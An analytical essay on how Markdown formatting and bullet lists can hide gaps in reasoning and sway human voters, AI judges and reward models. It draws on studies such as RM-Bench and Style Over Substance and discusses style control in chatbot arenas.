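> - **Old log files**: safe to delete, as no running program needs them
> - **Package cache**: can be cleared to free space
> - **Yesterday's crash**: logs may show the cause
> - **Other drive**: has room for a copy of the logs

The list is easier to scan, and each bullet looks reasonable by itself. But someone who follows it in order will delete the logs before reading that they might explain the crash.

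| What the prose states | What happens to it in the list |
|---|---|
| The logs may explain the crash, so they are worth copying | The reason and the advice become two unrelated facts |
| Copy the logs before deleting them | The order disappears |
| Copying is unnecessary if you know the cause | The condition disappears |
| Clear the cache only if you still need space | The cache looks as urgent as the logs |

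A more careful list avoids most of these problems:

> 1. Copy the old log files to another drive, unless you already know why the server crashed.
> 2. Delete the originals.
> 3. If you still have less than 10 GB free, clear the package cache.

The numbers show the order, and "unless" and "if" state the conditions. The problem with the first list was therefore that it lacked these words, although short bullets with bold labels make them easy to leave out.

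Leaving out connecting words can also hide a bad argument. In "Your disk is 95% full, so you need a bigger one," the reader can challenge the "so", since deleting files might be enough. If a model instead writes "Disk is 95% full" and "Buy a bigger disk" as separate bullets, it implies the same weak inference without stating it.

### Business plans at 3M

The complaint is much older than chatbots. *Strategic Stories*, by Shaw, Brown and Bromiley (*Harvard Business Review*, 1998), blamed bullets for weak business plans at the manufacturer 3M, where Shaw ran planning and had reviewed hundreds of plans. The article argues that bullets let planners write goals that would suit any company, and leave out how the goals relate and what the plan assumes about the business.

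They write that a list can show sequence, priority or membership in a group, but only one at a time. Their example is a five-year plan with three goals: raise market share by 25%, raise profits by 30% and introduce ten new products a year. Better marketing might raise market share and then profits, which would pay for new products. New products might instead raise both market share and profits. Or unexpected profits might pay for the advertising and new products that win market share.

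If the new products are late, the second plan fails, but the first could still raise market share and profits. There are 25 possible patterns of cause and effect among three goals and 543 among four, if we rule out loops and count the pattern with no links. A bare list fits all of them, so managers can approve it while each has a different plan in mind. Shaw and colleagues note that this vagueness can be politically useful.

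Their remedy is to write the plan as a story that sets out the company's situation, its main obstacle and how it will overcome that obstacle. They show a three-bullet plan for a division that makes graphics for vehicles, followed by a narrative version. The narrative is much more convincing, but it is also many times longer and adds facts about competitors, costs and technology. Much of the improvement could come from those facts. The narrative also keeps some of the structure of a list, since it introduces its three main proposals with "first", "second" and "third".

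### The Columbia slide

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers used PowerPoint slides to brief colleagues at NASA on the possible damage.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted one of these slides in its 2003 report, with criticism by Edward Tufte, an expert on information design. The slide spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of hierarchy, under a title suggesting that the test data were "conservative". Near the bottom, a bullet gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The foam was therefore about 640 times larger than anything in the data behind the damage model. (Later analysis put the figure at 400.)

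The slide contained the crucial fact but not its implication, that the tests couldn't show whether the shuttle was safe. Tufte suggested a title saying that the data showed the models were irrelevant. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that a senior manager could have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk, and criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers.

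This is good evidence that a layout can hide an important point, but not that bullets caused the disaster. The slide was also poorly worded, using "significant" or "significantly" five times with different meanings. The report also describes failures that had nothing to do with slides. Managers refused the engineers' request for images of the shuttle, the engineers who ran the damage model had little experience with it, and a 40-minute briefing shrank to a three-minute item at the managers' meeting.

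A reply to Tufte on the website Design Observer (2003) argued for this reason that PowerPoint was probably not a major contributor to the loss of the shuttle. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in the remarks the reply quotes, Tufte had already denied that PowerPoint caused the loss and complained only that it broke the argument into fragments.

Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* later criticised slides about foam on the shuttle Discovery, which flew in July 2006. He wrote that their bullets showed "effects without causes, actions without actors". Yet he judged from other documents that NASA's decision to launch was reasonable and well informed. So fragmented slides can come from sound or weak analysis, but they make it harder for a reader to tell which.

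### Whether the writer or the list is at fault

One reply to these critics is that a careless writer can leave out reasons in any format, and Shaw and colleagues partly accept it. They say that good managers wrote the vague plans and could have supplied the details if asked, and they warn that joining bullets with "and then" does not make a good plan. Working out how the points relate does help. They claim that writing full prose forces a planner to do this and that a bullet list lets the planner skip it.

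Reading experiments give some support to the idea that the connections between ideas matter. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), the psychologist Danielle McNamara and colleagues gave school students versions of a science text that differed in how explicitly they connected ideas. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the more connected version. Those who knew a lot understood the text more deeply when they read the less connected version, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves.

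People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well, so they may resemble the first group. An expert could see from the first disk-space list that the copy has to come before the deletion, but a beginner might not. However, McNamara's students were learning from accurate texts, and someone who follows a sound argument better when it includes "because" won't necessarily be better at noticing a false "because".

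A direct test would present arguments with a known flaw in both prose and bullets, with and without the connecting words. If readers missed the flaw more often in both formats when the connecting words were removed, the missing words would be a cause. If they missed it more often in bullets even with all the words present, the layout itself would be a cause.

### Wrong answers that people and AI judges prefer

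Most experiments on presentation and quality have used simple factual mistakes instead of gaps in an argument. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the number of factual errors, the quality of the English and the length. They checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not follow instructions. They then paired each version with every other version in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons.

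The judges were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers in the United States. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country also judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The table gives Elo ratings for some of the versions.

| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
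| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct with grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Crowd workers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, a win rate of about 58%. The major errors were obvious, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to treat stress. GPT-4 rated answers with minor errors 110 points above the short correct ones, and answers with major errors 90 points above correct ones in poor English.

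The experts did better, rating the short correct answers 137 points above the long ones with major errors. Each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so these ratings are rough.

The crowd workers probably missed the errors rather than deciding that they mattered less. When Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy alone, they rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as short correct ones (955 and 963). The site let them submit a verdict after 20 seconds, but reading two 100-word answers takes about 50 seconds at 240 words per minute. Arena voters may check answers to their own questions more carefully, but they can also vote without checking anything.

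The experiment did not test headings, bullets or bold text in any of its 12 versions. It shows that length and fluent English can outweigh accuracy, but it doesn't show that formatting can.

### What AI judges penalise

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an AI judge replaces arena voters. The researchers asked the judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. They then correlated models' overall scores with their scores on each criterion and averaged the results over four AI judges.

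| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The high correlation for style doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts. The same judge gave both the style score and the overall score, so a good overall impression could have raised the style score. Correctness also had a high correlation, as we would expect if better models tend to write both more accurately and more clearly.

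Feuer and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because it changed the answers. They took the responses of the top-scoring model, a small fine-tuned version of Llama 3, and applied one type of change at a time to all of them. Changing an important fact in each response lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the responses lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. If the original score had been 50, these changes would have reduced it to 43.5, 18.5 and 2.

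The judge in this experiment, GPT-4o mini, was told to consider conciseness as well as correctness, so the heavy penalty for shorter answers is surprising. But one change altered a single fact in a long response, while another rewrote the whole response. Some compressed responses may also have lost useful explanation or formatting, even though the rewriting model was told to keep every factual claim.

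Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two benchmarks with known correct answers, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Their correlations were 0.65 and 0.68 with Chatbot Arena, and only 0.51 and 0.40 with Arena-Hard-Auto. These numbers are very uncertain with only eight models. For example, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.89.

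For a firmer comparison, the researchers built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 data points. They conclude that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with these measures. This is a reason not to use such judges as the only test of a model, but it doesn't identify Markdown as the cause, because an answer can be pleasant to read in many other ways. The judges also date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may weigh errors differently.

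### Correct and incorrect answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), on which the RightDiff reward models were tested, comes closer to separating accuracy from layout. It pairs each of 1,327 prompts with a good and a bad answer. The bad answers contain factual errors, broken code or wrong mathematical results, or they help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

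Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed Markdown. A reward model scores all six answers, which gives nine comparisons between a good answer and a bad one. The benchmark groups these by style:

- **Easy** pairs have the good answer in the more elaborate style.
- **Normal** pairs have both answers in the same style.
- **Hard** pairs have the bad answer in the more elaborate style.

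Guessing would give 50% in each group. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, including the five below.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| OffsetBias | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

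Skywork had the best average. A rough calculation compares how much it valued content and style. Let $c$ be the advantage of the good answer in log-odds and $s$ the advantage of the more elaborate style. Then

$$\text{logit}(0.890) = c + s, \qquad \text{logit}(0.466) = c - s,$$

where the logit of a probability is its log-odds. The solution is $c \approx 0.98$ and $s \approx 1.11$, so style mattered slightly more than being right. The same $c$ predicts an accuracy of 73% on normal pairs, close to the actual 74.7%.

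The problem was worse where the answers required reasoning. On hard pairs, Skywork gave the correct answer the higher score only 28.4% of the time in maths and 30.7% in coding. Training a chatbot on these scores would often have rewarded an elaborate wrong solution over a plainer correct one.

SOLAR, a chatbot whose training implicitly defines a score for answers, was instead more accurate when the good answer had the simpler style, which suggests that it preferred shorter or plainer answers. So a preference for elaborate answers was common among these models but not universal.

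### Layout or length

The three styles differ in more than layout. The table gives the average number of tokens in the good answers.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed plain text | Detailed Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Maths | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

In chat, the detailed plain answers are almost nine times as long as the concise ones. Two of the three comparisons in the hard group pair a concise good answer with a detailed bad one, so hard accuracy depends heavily on length and detail. Only the third, which pairs a plain good answer with a bad one in Markdown, mainly tests formatting.

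Even that comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of Markdown. Liu and colleagues made the plain versions by asking GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content. This cut the average safety answer from 385 tokens to 172. Markdown symbols are unlikely to make up more than half of an answer, so GPT-4o probably removed some of the text too. The code answers shrank by only 5%, so they provide a better test of Markdown alone.

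In one example from the paper, sentences without any Markdown misled a reward model. A correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a vague final clause to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, above the correct one.

Higher hard accuracy doesn't always mean a weaker preference for lists. OffsetBias scored higher on hard pairs than FsfairX, the model it started from, but had a stronger preference for lists in the same-content tests by Zhang and colleagues. Its extra training may have raised its score by making it less sensitive to length or bold text. A developer who wants to reduce a reward model's preference for lists should therefore check the comparison between plain text and Markdown rather than the combined hard score.

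Researchers still use the benchmark. *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, describes the same nine comparisons and three measures of accuracy. Scores have improved from 70.1% for the best model in 2024 to 76.1% for the larger RightDiff model in 2026. But an overall score can rise because a model recognises errors better, even if style sways it as much as before.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict the performance of chatbots trained with them. They compared four reward models from the same family, each used to train one chatbot. Chatbots lost less of their Arena-Hard-Auto score under style control when their reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat. Across maths, coding and safety tasks, RM-Bench results correlated at 0.55 with the chatbots' performance, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few reward models, neither correlation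 was statistically significant.

### Whether lists weaken a model's own reasoning

Besides making weak reasoning easier to miss, a structured layout could cause mistakes. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If a model has to write short bullets, it may leave out intermediate steps that would have helped it reach the right answer.

The closest evidence concerns JSON, a strict format programs use to exchange named values. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared three ways of getting a model to answer in such a format. JSON mode forces the output to be valid JSON, a looser method only asks for the format in the prompt, and the loosest lets the model answer in ordinary language and then converts the answer.

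JSON mode did much worse than requesting the format in the prompt on a task that required joining the last letters of several words. For most models, answering in ordinary language and then converting the answer to the required format was nearly as accurate as using ordinary language alone. But strict formats sometimes helped. JSON mode clearly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on a medical diagnosis task, perhaps because it limited the model to the permitted choices.

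The order of the fields could explain some of the losses. If the JSON puts the answer field before the explanation field, the model must answer before writing out any steps. Putting the explanation first would avoid this while keeping JSON.

The software company .txt, which sells tools for structured output, disputed the paper in *Say What You Mean* (2024). It argued that poor prompts had put structured output at a disadvantage. After rewriting the prompts, it reported slightly better results with structure than without. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its criticism is reasonable because a fair comparison needs equally good instructions for every format.

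JSON mode also restricts a model in a way that a Markdown list doesn't. A missing quotation mark or bracket makes JSON invalid, so the software limits which tokens the model can write. A list item can contain several sentences, with words like "because" and "unless", and a numbered list may even encourage the model to work through a problem in order. We therefore can't assume that lists cause the same losses as JSON mode.

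Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots to use more bold text and lists. The chatbots' maths scores rose with iterative DPO and fell with PPO, but training changed much more than their formatting, so the formatting may not explain either result.

A better test would give one model the same problems and ask for answers in full prose, numbered steps in full sentences, or bullets of a few words. If only the short bullets lowered accuracy, the missing steps would be the likely cause. Researchers would also have to control how much the model reasons before answering, since the answer's layout is less likely to affect the reasoning of a "thinking" model. Such a model may still give the user a short list of conclusions without the steps needed to check them.

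## Judges that ignore where an answer will be read

Markdown headers, lists and bold text help a reader only when software renders them. Chat windows do this, but chatbots also answer through loudspeakers, text messages and other companies' programs, where Markdown symbols can be useless or harmful. A learned judge may have no information about where an answer will appear.

### One answer in six settings

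The formatted disk-space answer would fare very differently depending on where it went.

| Setting | What happens to the Markdown | What would work better |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The marks become a header, a code block and a list | Perhaps nothing |
| Voice assistant | Speech software reads the marks aloud or drops them | One or two spoken sentences |
| Text message | The phone shows the hash signs, asterisks and backticks | Short plain prose |
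| Email | The marks stay visible unless something converts them | Plain prose, or the email program's own formatting |
| Program that runs the command | The marks and the explanation can cause an error | The command alone |
| Conversation with someone upset about lost files | The marks display correctly, but the reply may seem impersonal | A few ordinary sentences |

A good answer from a voice assistant needs different wording from a written one, because a listener can't glance back at a list or copy a command. For example, it could be "Type d f, space, hyphen h, and look at the column called Avail." Only removing the Markdown symbols from a written answer leaves a title on its own, followed by fragments such as "Size, total capacity".

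OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar example. A user asks a voice assistant what to consider when planning a 30th birthday party. The approved reply names a few things in one sentence and offers more detail, while the rejected reply has seven bullets with bold-style labels. OpenAI objects that the second reply overloads the user with detail, so removing the bullets wouldn't fix it. But when another user asks a voice assistant for a detailed explanation of the causes of the First World War, OpenAI approves the longer answer and rejects the shorter one.

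The prose version of the disk-space answer has 146 characters and fits in one SMS, which holds 160. Emoji and backticks aren't in the standard SMS alphabet, and phones split long messages that contain them into parts of 67 characters, so the Markdown version needs three parts.

Email programs can display headings and bullets, but generally only if they are written in HTML, the language of web pages. When someone pastes Markdown into an email, the recipient therefore tends to see the asterisks.

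A program that runs the command needs only the command. Bash, a common Linux command line, runs any text between backticks and replaces it with the output. If the program passed the whole code block to Bash, Bash would run df -h and then try to run the resulting table as another command.

The setting can also change what an answer should contain. In another example from OpenAI, a model must add type annotations to code that may have a bug. If the request asks for only the modified code, the model should return just that and leave the bug alone. In a chat, it should also point out the possible bug, which the approved reply does in a bulleted note.

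In a conversation with someone in distress, unlike in the other cases, the Markdown displays as intended, but headers and bullets could make a reply read like a leaflet. When a user writes that he is still grieving for his father, the reply OpenAI approves uses three short paragraphs, though its suggestions of a support group, a therapist and a journal would fit easily in a list. The rejected reply is also in prose, and OpenAI faults it for ignoring the user's feelings, so this example alone is weak evidence about formatting.

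Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.5 ban bullet points when the model declines a request, because extra care can help "soften the blow". This is a reasonable guess about how people react to bad news, and researchers could test it by showing people the same refusal with and without bullet points.

### What the judge's input leaves out

Like Arena, Scale AI showed its voters Markdown rendered as rich text, so people who voted for a bulleted answer had seen the bullets formatted on a screen. A reward model receives the same raw text whether the answer will be displayed as rich text, read aloud, or shown on a phone with the asterisks visible.

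The missing information might be in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. It could state, for example, that software will read the answers aloud. But a reward model can't use a system prompt that its input leaves out. Even if the input includes one, the model is unlikely to learn to use it unless the training data contain comparisons whose winner depends on the system prompt.

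Distress is easier to recognise than where an answer will be read, because it usually shows in the user's words. A judge that reads the whole conversation could learn to prefer prose for a grieving user but still fail to detect that the answers are for a voice assistant.

Without information about the setting, a reward model can only learn an average. Suppose a share $w$ of its training pairs come from a voice assistant and the rest from a chat window. If Markdown wins with probability $p_{\text{chat}}$ in one and $p_{\text{voice}}$ in the other, the best-fitting credit for Markdown is

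$$\text{logit}\big((1-w)\,p_{\text{chat}} + w\,p_{\text{voice}}\big).$$

If Markdown wins 65% of chat pairs and 5% of voice pairs, and voice pairs make up 5% of the data, the average win rate is 62% and the credit is about 0.49. The reward model would then add 0.49 to the score of a Markdown answer even for a voice assistant. Adding more voice data wouldn't solve the problem, because once voice made up over a quarter of the pairs, the credit would turn negative and the reward model would penalise Markdown in chat windows too.

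OpenAI's example of an HTML form shows the same problem. A developer asks for a basic web form "with no markdown formatting". One reply contains only the code, and the other says "Sure!" and puts the code in a code block. OpenAI approves only the first, because the developer's program might insert the reply directly into a file. It notes that the ratings would be reversed without the phrase about Markdown.

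A judge that saw only the two replies would have to give the same verdict whether or not the request contained the phrase, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases. On a test set where half of the requests contained the phrase, its accuracy would be 50%, however capable it was.

### Testing whether a judge adapts

The same-content tests by Zhang and colleagues, Soumik, and Bharadwaj and colleagues show that many judges prefer Markdown, but they didn't vary where the answers would be read. A judge that chose Markdown in nine pairs out of ten might still have switched to prose if told that the answers would be played through a loudspeaker.

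A direct test would give a judge the same pairs with different stated settings. One instruction could say that a chat window will display the answer, and another that software will read it aloud. If $m_{\text{chat}}$ and $m_{\text{voice}}$ are the shares of verdicts for Markdown, the quantity of interest is

$$D = m_{\text{chat}} - m_{\text{voice}}.$$

A judge that ignores the setting has a $D$ of about zero, however strongly it favours Markdown. With 200 separate pairs for each setting, the margin of error would be at most 10 points, which is small compared with the change we hope to see. The test should also include an irrelevant statement, such as one about the screen's colour, to check that the judge doesn't change its verdict whenever the instructions mention a display.

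Running the test twice would be worthwhile, once with the setting stated in the judge's own instructions and once with it stated only in the chatbot's system prompt. A judge might adapt to the setting in the first case but overlook it in the second, where it is part of a long prompt written for another model. A developer could fix that by copying the setting into the judge's instructions. If the judge ignores the setting in both cases, the developer would need a better judge.

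Some evidence suggests that a judge's standards should at least differ between datasets. Cao and colleagues calculated their new attribute weights separately for each of 17 datasets, using part of each dataset's preference labels. This raised the judges' average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain fell to 3.99 points without RM-Bench, where the style differences are so clear that the labels are easy to predict.

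The right weights sometimes had opposite signs in different datasets. More verbose answers tended to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K, so a judge that treats length the same way everywhere will be wrong on one of them. These datasets don't correspond to chat windows and voice assistants, but the effect of formatting could easily reverse between settings like those in the same way.

If so, a developer wouldn't need much data to adapt a judge. With 256 labelled pairs per dataset, four judges tested by Cao and colleagues gained 1.7 to 4.1 points of accuracy from new weights. Fine-tuning them on the same number of labels changed their accuracy by −2.1 to +1.9 points. A company with a voice assistant could play a few hundred pairs of answers to listeners and fit new weights to their choices. The weight for bullets would probably turn negative.

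This would work even if the judge understood nothing about speech, but the company would have to know which weights to use for each answer. Using one set of weights for all voice answers would fail when a user asks a voice assistant to email them a shopping list.

### When a drop in confidence is correct

A reward model that reacts to formatting can look unreliable even when the reaction is right. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how ten kinds of change affect reward models, including noise in the user's prompt and changes in the style of the answers. It measures confidence as the win probability that the reward model's scores imply for the preferred answer, then tests whether this falls on average from its original value, $M$, to its value after the change, $M'$. This is more sensitive than counting how often the reward model changes its choice, because a fall from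 95% to 55% leaves the choice the same.

The reward model fails if the fall is statistically significant and its effect size,

$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean}(M-M')}{\text{standard deviation}(M-M')},$$

exceeds a margin chosen by the user of the test. The effect size depends on how consistent the fall is as well as how large it is. If confidence drops by an average of 1 point with a standard deviation of 1 point, the effect size is 1. A much larger average drop of 20 points with a standard deviation of 40 has an effect size of only 0.5. The definition that Zang and colleagues start from, by contrast, applies the margin to the average drop itself, so the same margin can lead to different conclusions under the definition and under the test.

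A bigger difficulty for formatting is that some drops in confidence are correct. If a user asks for a table and the change turns the preferred answer's table into a paragraph, the reward model's confidence in that answer should drop. The test would count this drop as a weakness, but would pass a reward model that gave no credit for following the user's request.

The method would be more useful for formatting if researchers first sorted the examples by whether the format ought to matter. If a chat user stated no preference, changing the format should leave the judge's confidence in the preferred answer about the same. If the user asked for a table, removing it should lower that confidence. Adding Markdown to the preferred answer in a voice conversation should also lower it, and it would be a warning sign if it didn't.

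### The cost of ignoring formatting

A developer worried about format bias may tell the judge to ignore formatting. If the judge follows that instruction, bullets will no longer raise a weak answer's score. But the judge will also score a paragraph as highly as a table when the user asked for a table, and it won't penalize asterisks in a text message.

Whether this instruction helps depends on how often format matters. Suppose that in 10 of 100 comparisons, the two answers differ only in whether they follow a format the user or developer requested. A judge that normally gets 9 of these right would get about 5 right by guessing, so it would lose about 4. The instruction improves accuracy overall only if it corrects more than 4 verdicts among the other 90. That might happen in casual chat, where few people specify a format, but probably not in a product whose system prompt specifies one for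 every answer.

A better instruction would tell the judge to credit formatting that the user or developer asked for, or that the setting clearly needs, and otherwise to compare only the content. The RightDiff reward models already credit formatting that the user requested. Unstated needs are harder to specify because the judge has to infer how the reader will use the answer.

A short program can check some formatting rules without a learned judge, such as whether a text message contains Markdown or whether a reply is valid JSON. An AI judge can then compare the content of the answers that pass. This keeps the judge's layout preferences out of the format check, and instructing the judge to ignore formatting does less harm because the program has already removed answers that break those rules.

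Such a program would still get some cases wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user demands a "YES" or "NO" answer to whether a private person's phone number starts with 5. Either word would reveal something private, so the approved reply breaks the format and declines in a sentence. A program that enforced the user's format would reject that reply.

### What developers tell their models

Developers have their own formatting rules, which differ even for ordinary chat. The first Model Spec, published in May (OpenAI, 2024), described an "interactive" setting, on by default, in which the model used Markdown and a chatty style.

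The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes Markdown the default "unless otherwise specified". A developer can specify another format by supplying a JSON template or asking for plain output. It also calls for models to use formatting "judiciously", to help the user scan the response. These rules are all guidelines, the lowest of the five levels of authority described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so developer and user instructions take priority. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of the changes don't mention formatting.

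This default works only if the software showing the answer displays Markdown as formatting. A developer who connects a model to a text-message service has to know that Markdown won't display there and tell the model so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for API developers, recommends adapting its suggested prompts to the "product surface", or where people will use the product.

OpenAI has also tried to reduce formatting in the models themselves. It said its May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and the API, would give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". ChatGPT displays Markdown, so the change evidently wasn't meant to fix stray asterisks.

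In September 2025, Anthropic's *System prompts* for its chat apps instructed Claude to write reports, documents and explanations in prose, without bullets, numbered lists or "excessive bolded text", unless the user asked for a list. Each bullet Claude did use had to be at least one or two sentences long, unless the user wanted something else. This minimum length would discourage the fragments that made the bulleted advice about deleting log files misleading.

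A later prompt, for Claude Fable 5, calls for "the minimum formatting needed for clarity" and allows lists when the user requests them or the content has many parts. Breunig (2026) quotes it from an unofficial copy and compares it with the newer Fable 5.1 prompt in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*. The wording may have changed again since, because Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Fable 5.2's launch on 9 November 2026.

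Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that we can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model did before it was told not to. If that is true of these rules, Claude tended to use more bullets than Anthropic wanted. Training that rewarded formatting too much could explain this, but Claude could also have learned the habit from example answers.

AI judges can favor answers that break such rules. In Soumik's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred Markdown for factual questions, though Anthropic's instructions for its apps would often have called for prose. A developer using Claude to check whether another model follows Anthropic's rules would need to include them in the judge's prompt, or the judge might reward answers that break them.

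The right format also depends on the user. According to Anthropic, the prompt for Claude Opus 5 directs people who want a particular formatting style to a settings field called "user preferences", so two people can ask the same question in the same app and reasonably expect different layouts. A judge would need to see those preferences to score the answers fairly, particularly since people differ so much in how they feel about lists.

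Anthropic says its published instructions cover Claude's website and mobile apps but not the API, through which other companies use its models. SEAL Showdown got its answers through APIs, so its voters probably judged Claude without the formatting rules used in Claude's own apps. Voters who rejected one of Claude's bulleted answers there might have been rejecting a layout that app users would rarely get. The API also serves programs and text-message services, where plain output like o3's can be the better choice, even though it did poorly on Showdown.

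## Whether style control removes bias or quality

Style control counts the list items in an answer but doesn't measure whether they help anyone. Removing the average advantage of formatted answers makes a ranking fairer if they win because they impress voters, but it takes away credit that a model earned if they win because people find them easier to use.

### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is a common cause of two things, which can make them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Severe illness, for example, makes patients more likely to get a treatment and more likely to die, so a fair test of the treatment has to compare equally ill patients.

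A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure would hide most of the drug's effect on strokes.

Li and colleagues describe style control as an adjustment for confounding variables. But formatting can't cause an arena to pick a particular model, since the arena usually picks at random and the model then writes the formatting. When we ask how a model affects votes, its formatting is therefore a mediator. The model can affect the vote in at least three ways:

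- The model writes better content, and the voter prefers it.
- The model adds formatting that makes the answer easier to use, and the voter prefers it.
- The model adds formatting that makes the answer look better than it is, and the voter prefers it.

The raw ranking includes all three effects. Style control holds the amount of formatting equal, so it removes the average effect of both useful and merely impressive formatting. It can't remove only the undeserved part, because counts of headers or list items don't distinguish between the two.

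Content confounds estimates of how much formatting itself affects votes, because an answer with six good points is more likely both to contain a list and to win.

(Users who choose which models to compare could add confounding of another kind. On Compar:IA, however, the formatting-only estimate for bold was 20.2% higher odds among randomly chosen pairs, close to the 19.0% for all battles.)

### The case for removing formatting

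The argument for style control starts from the claim that formatting sways voters regardless of content. A test by Bharadwaj and colleagues supports this claim, since most people preferred the more structured of two versions with the same content. But the effect could be much smaller in an ordinary battle, where the answers also differ in content.

Removing any effect formatting has on votes is fair only if voters gain nothing from the formatting. They may gain something, since experiments with lessons suggest that headings and bold text help people remember what they read. It is more plausible that voters reward formatting more than it helps them, but that would justify removing only part of its advantage. Style control removes all of the average advantage it estimates. An arena could subtract half instead, though nobody has measured what fraction would be right.

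Another reason to control for formatting is that a ranking should measure what a model can do, and formatting is easy to change. A company that sets the layout in its own system prompt may only care which model writes the best content. But most people use a chatbot with its default settings, so they don't benefit if it could write a clear table but doesn't.

Li and colleagues support their approach with an example of two imaginary models. Model A writes correct but terse answers, while Model B is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery answers with great Markdown. They conclude that A is better on substance and B on style. The case for style control looks easy here because B is less accurate. If both models were equally accurate and B's answers were easier to follow, many people would say B was better.

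### The case for keeping formatting

Good answers are often better organised, which is where the opposite argument starts, but organisation doesn't depend on Markdown. An answer can order its points sensibly in prose, and bullets don't prevent bad ordering, such as telling someone to delete their log files before mentioning that the logs might explain a crash. Style control would count the bullets the same way however well they were organised.

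Supporters of the raw ranking also have to claim that voters reward style because it gives them what they want. In Arena's analysis of tone, for example, answers with a very negative tone beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users type prompts such as "Roast me". A harsh answer gives those users what they asked for, but a regression that controls for tone still adjusts for its harshness.

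A table can likewise be part of a good answer if the user asked for one. But most prompts don't request a layout, and voters can prefer an answer for bad reasons. Crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment, for instance, preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones.

Style control subtracts the average effect of formatting, so the argument that removing the formatting advantage removes merit is only partly right. Suppose bold text adds 0.05 to the log-odds of winning for a typical model, but 0.12 for a model that is unusually good at choosing what to emphasise. The regression would remove roughly 0.05, and the second model would keep the other 0.07. A model whose bold text is useful but no better than average would get no credit for it.

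### One set of votes, two explanations

Suppose two models write equally good content, but Model A formats 80% of its answers and Model B formats 20%, at random and independently of each other. When only one answer is formatted, it wins 60% of the time.

| Formatted answers | Share of battles | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 60% |
| Only B's | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 40% |
| Both or neither | 32% | 50% |

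Model A's overall win rate is

$$0.64 \times 0.60 + 0.04 \times 0.40 + 0.32 \times 0.50 = 0.56.$$

A scores about 42 points higher than B under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With style control, the two score the same, because they win equally often when their formatting matches.

If readers gain nothing from the formatting, the adjusted ranking is right. The raw ranking is right if formatting makes the answers enough better to read to justify the extra six percentage points. Both explanations predict the same votes, so we couldn't determine which is true by collecting more battles.

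The truth could also lie in between. If a share $s$ of the formatting advantage reflects a real benefit, A deserves to win

$$50\% + 6s \text{ percentage points}$$

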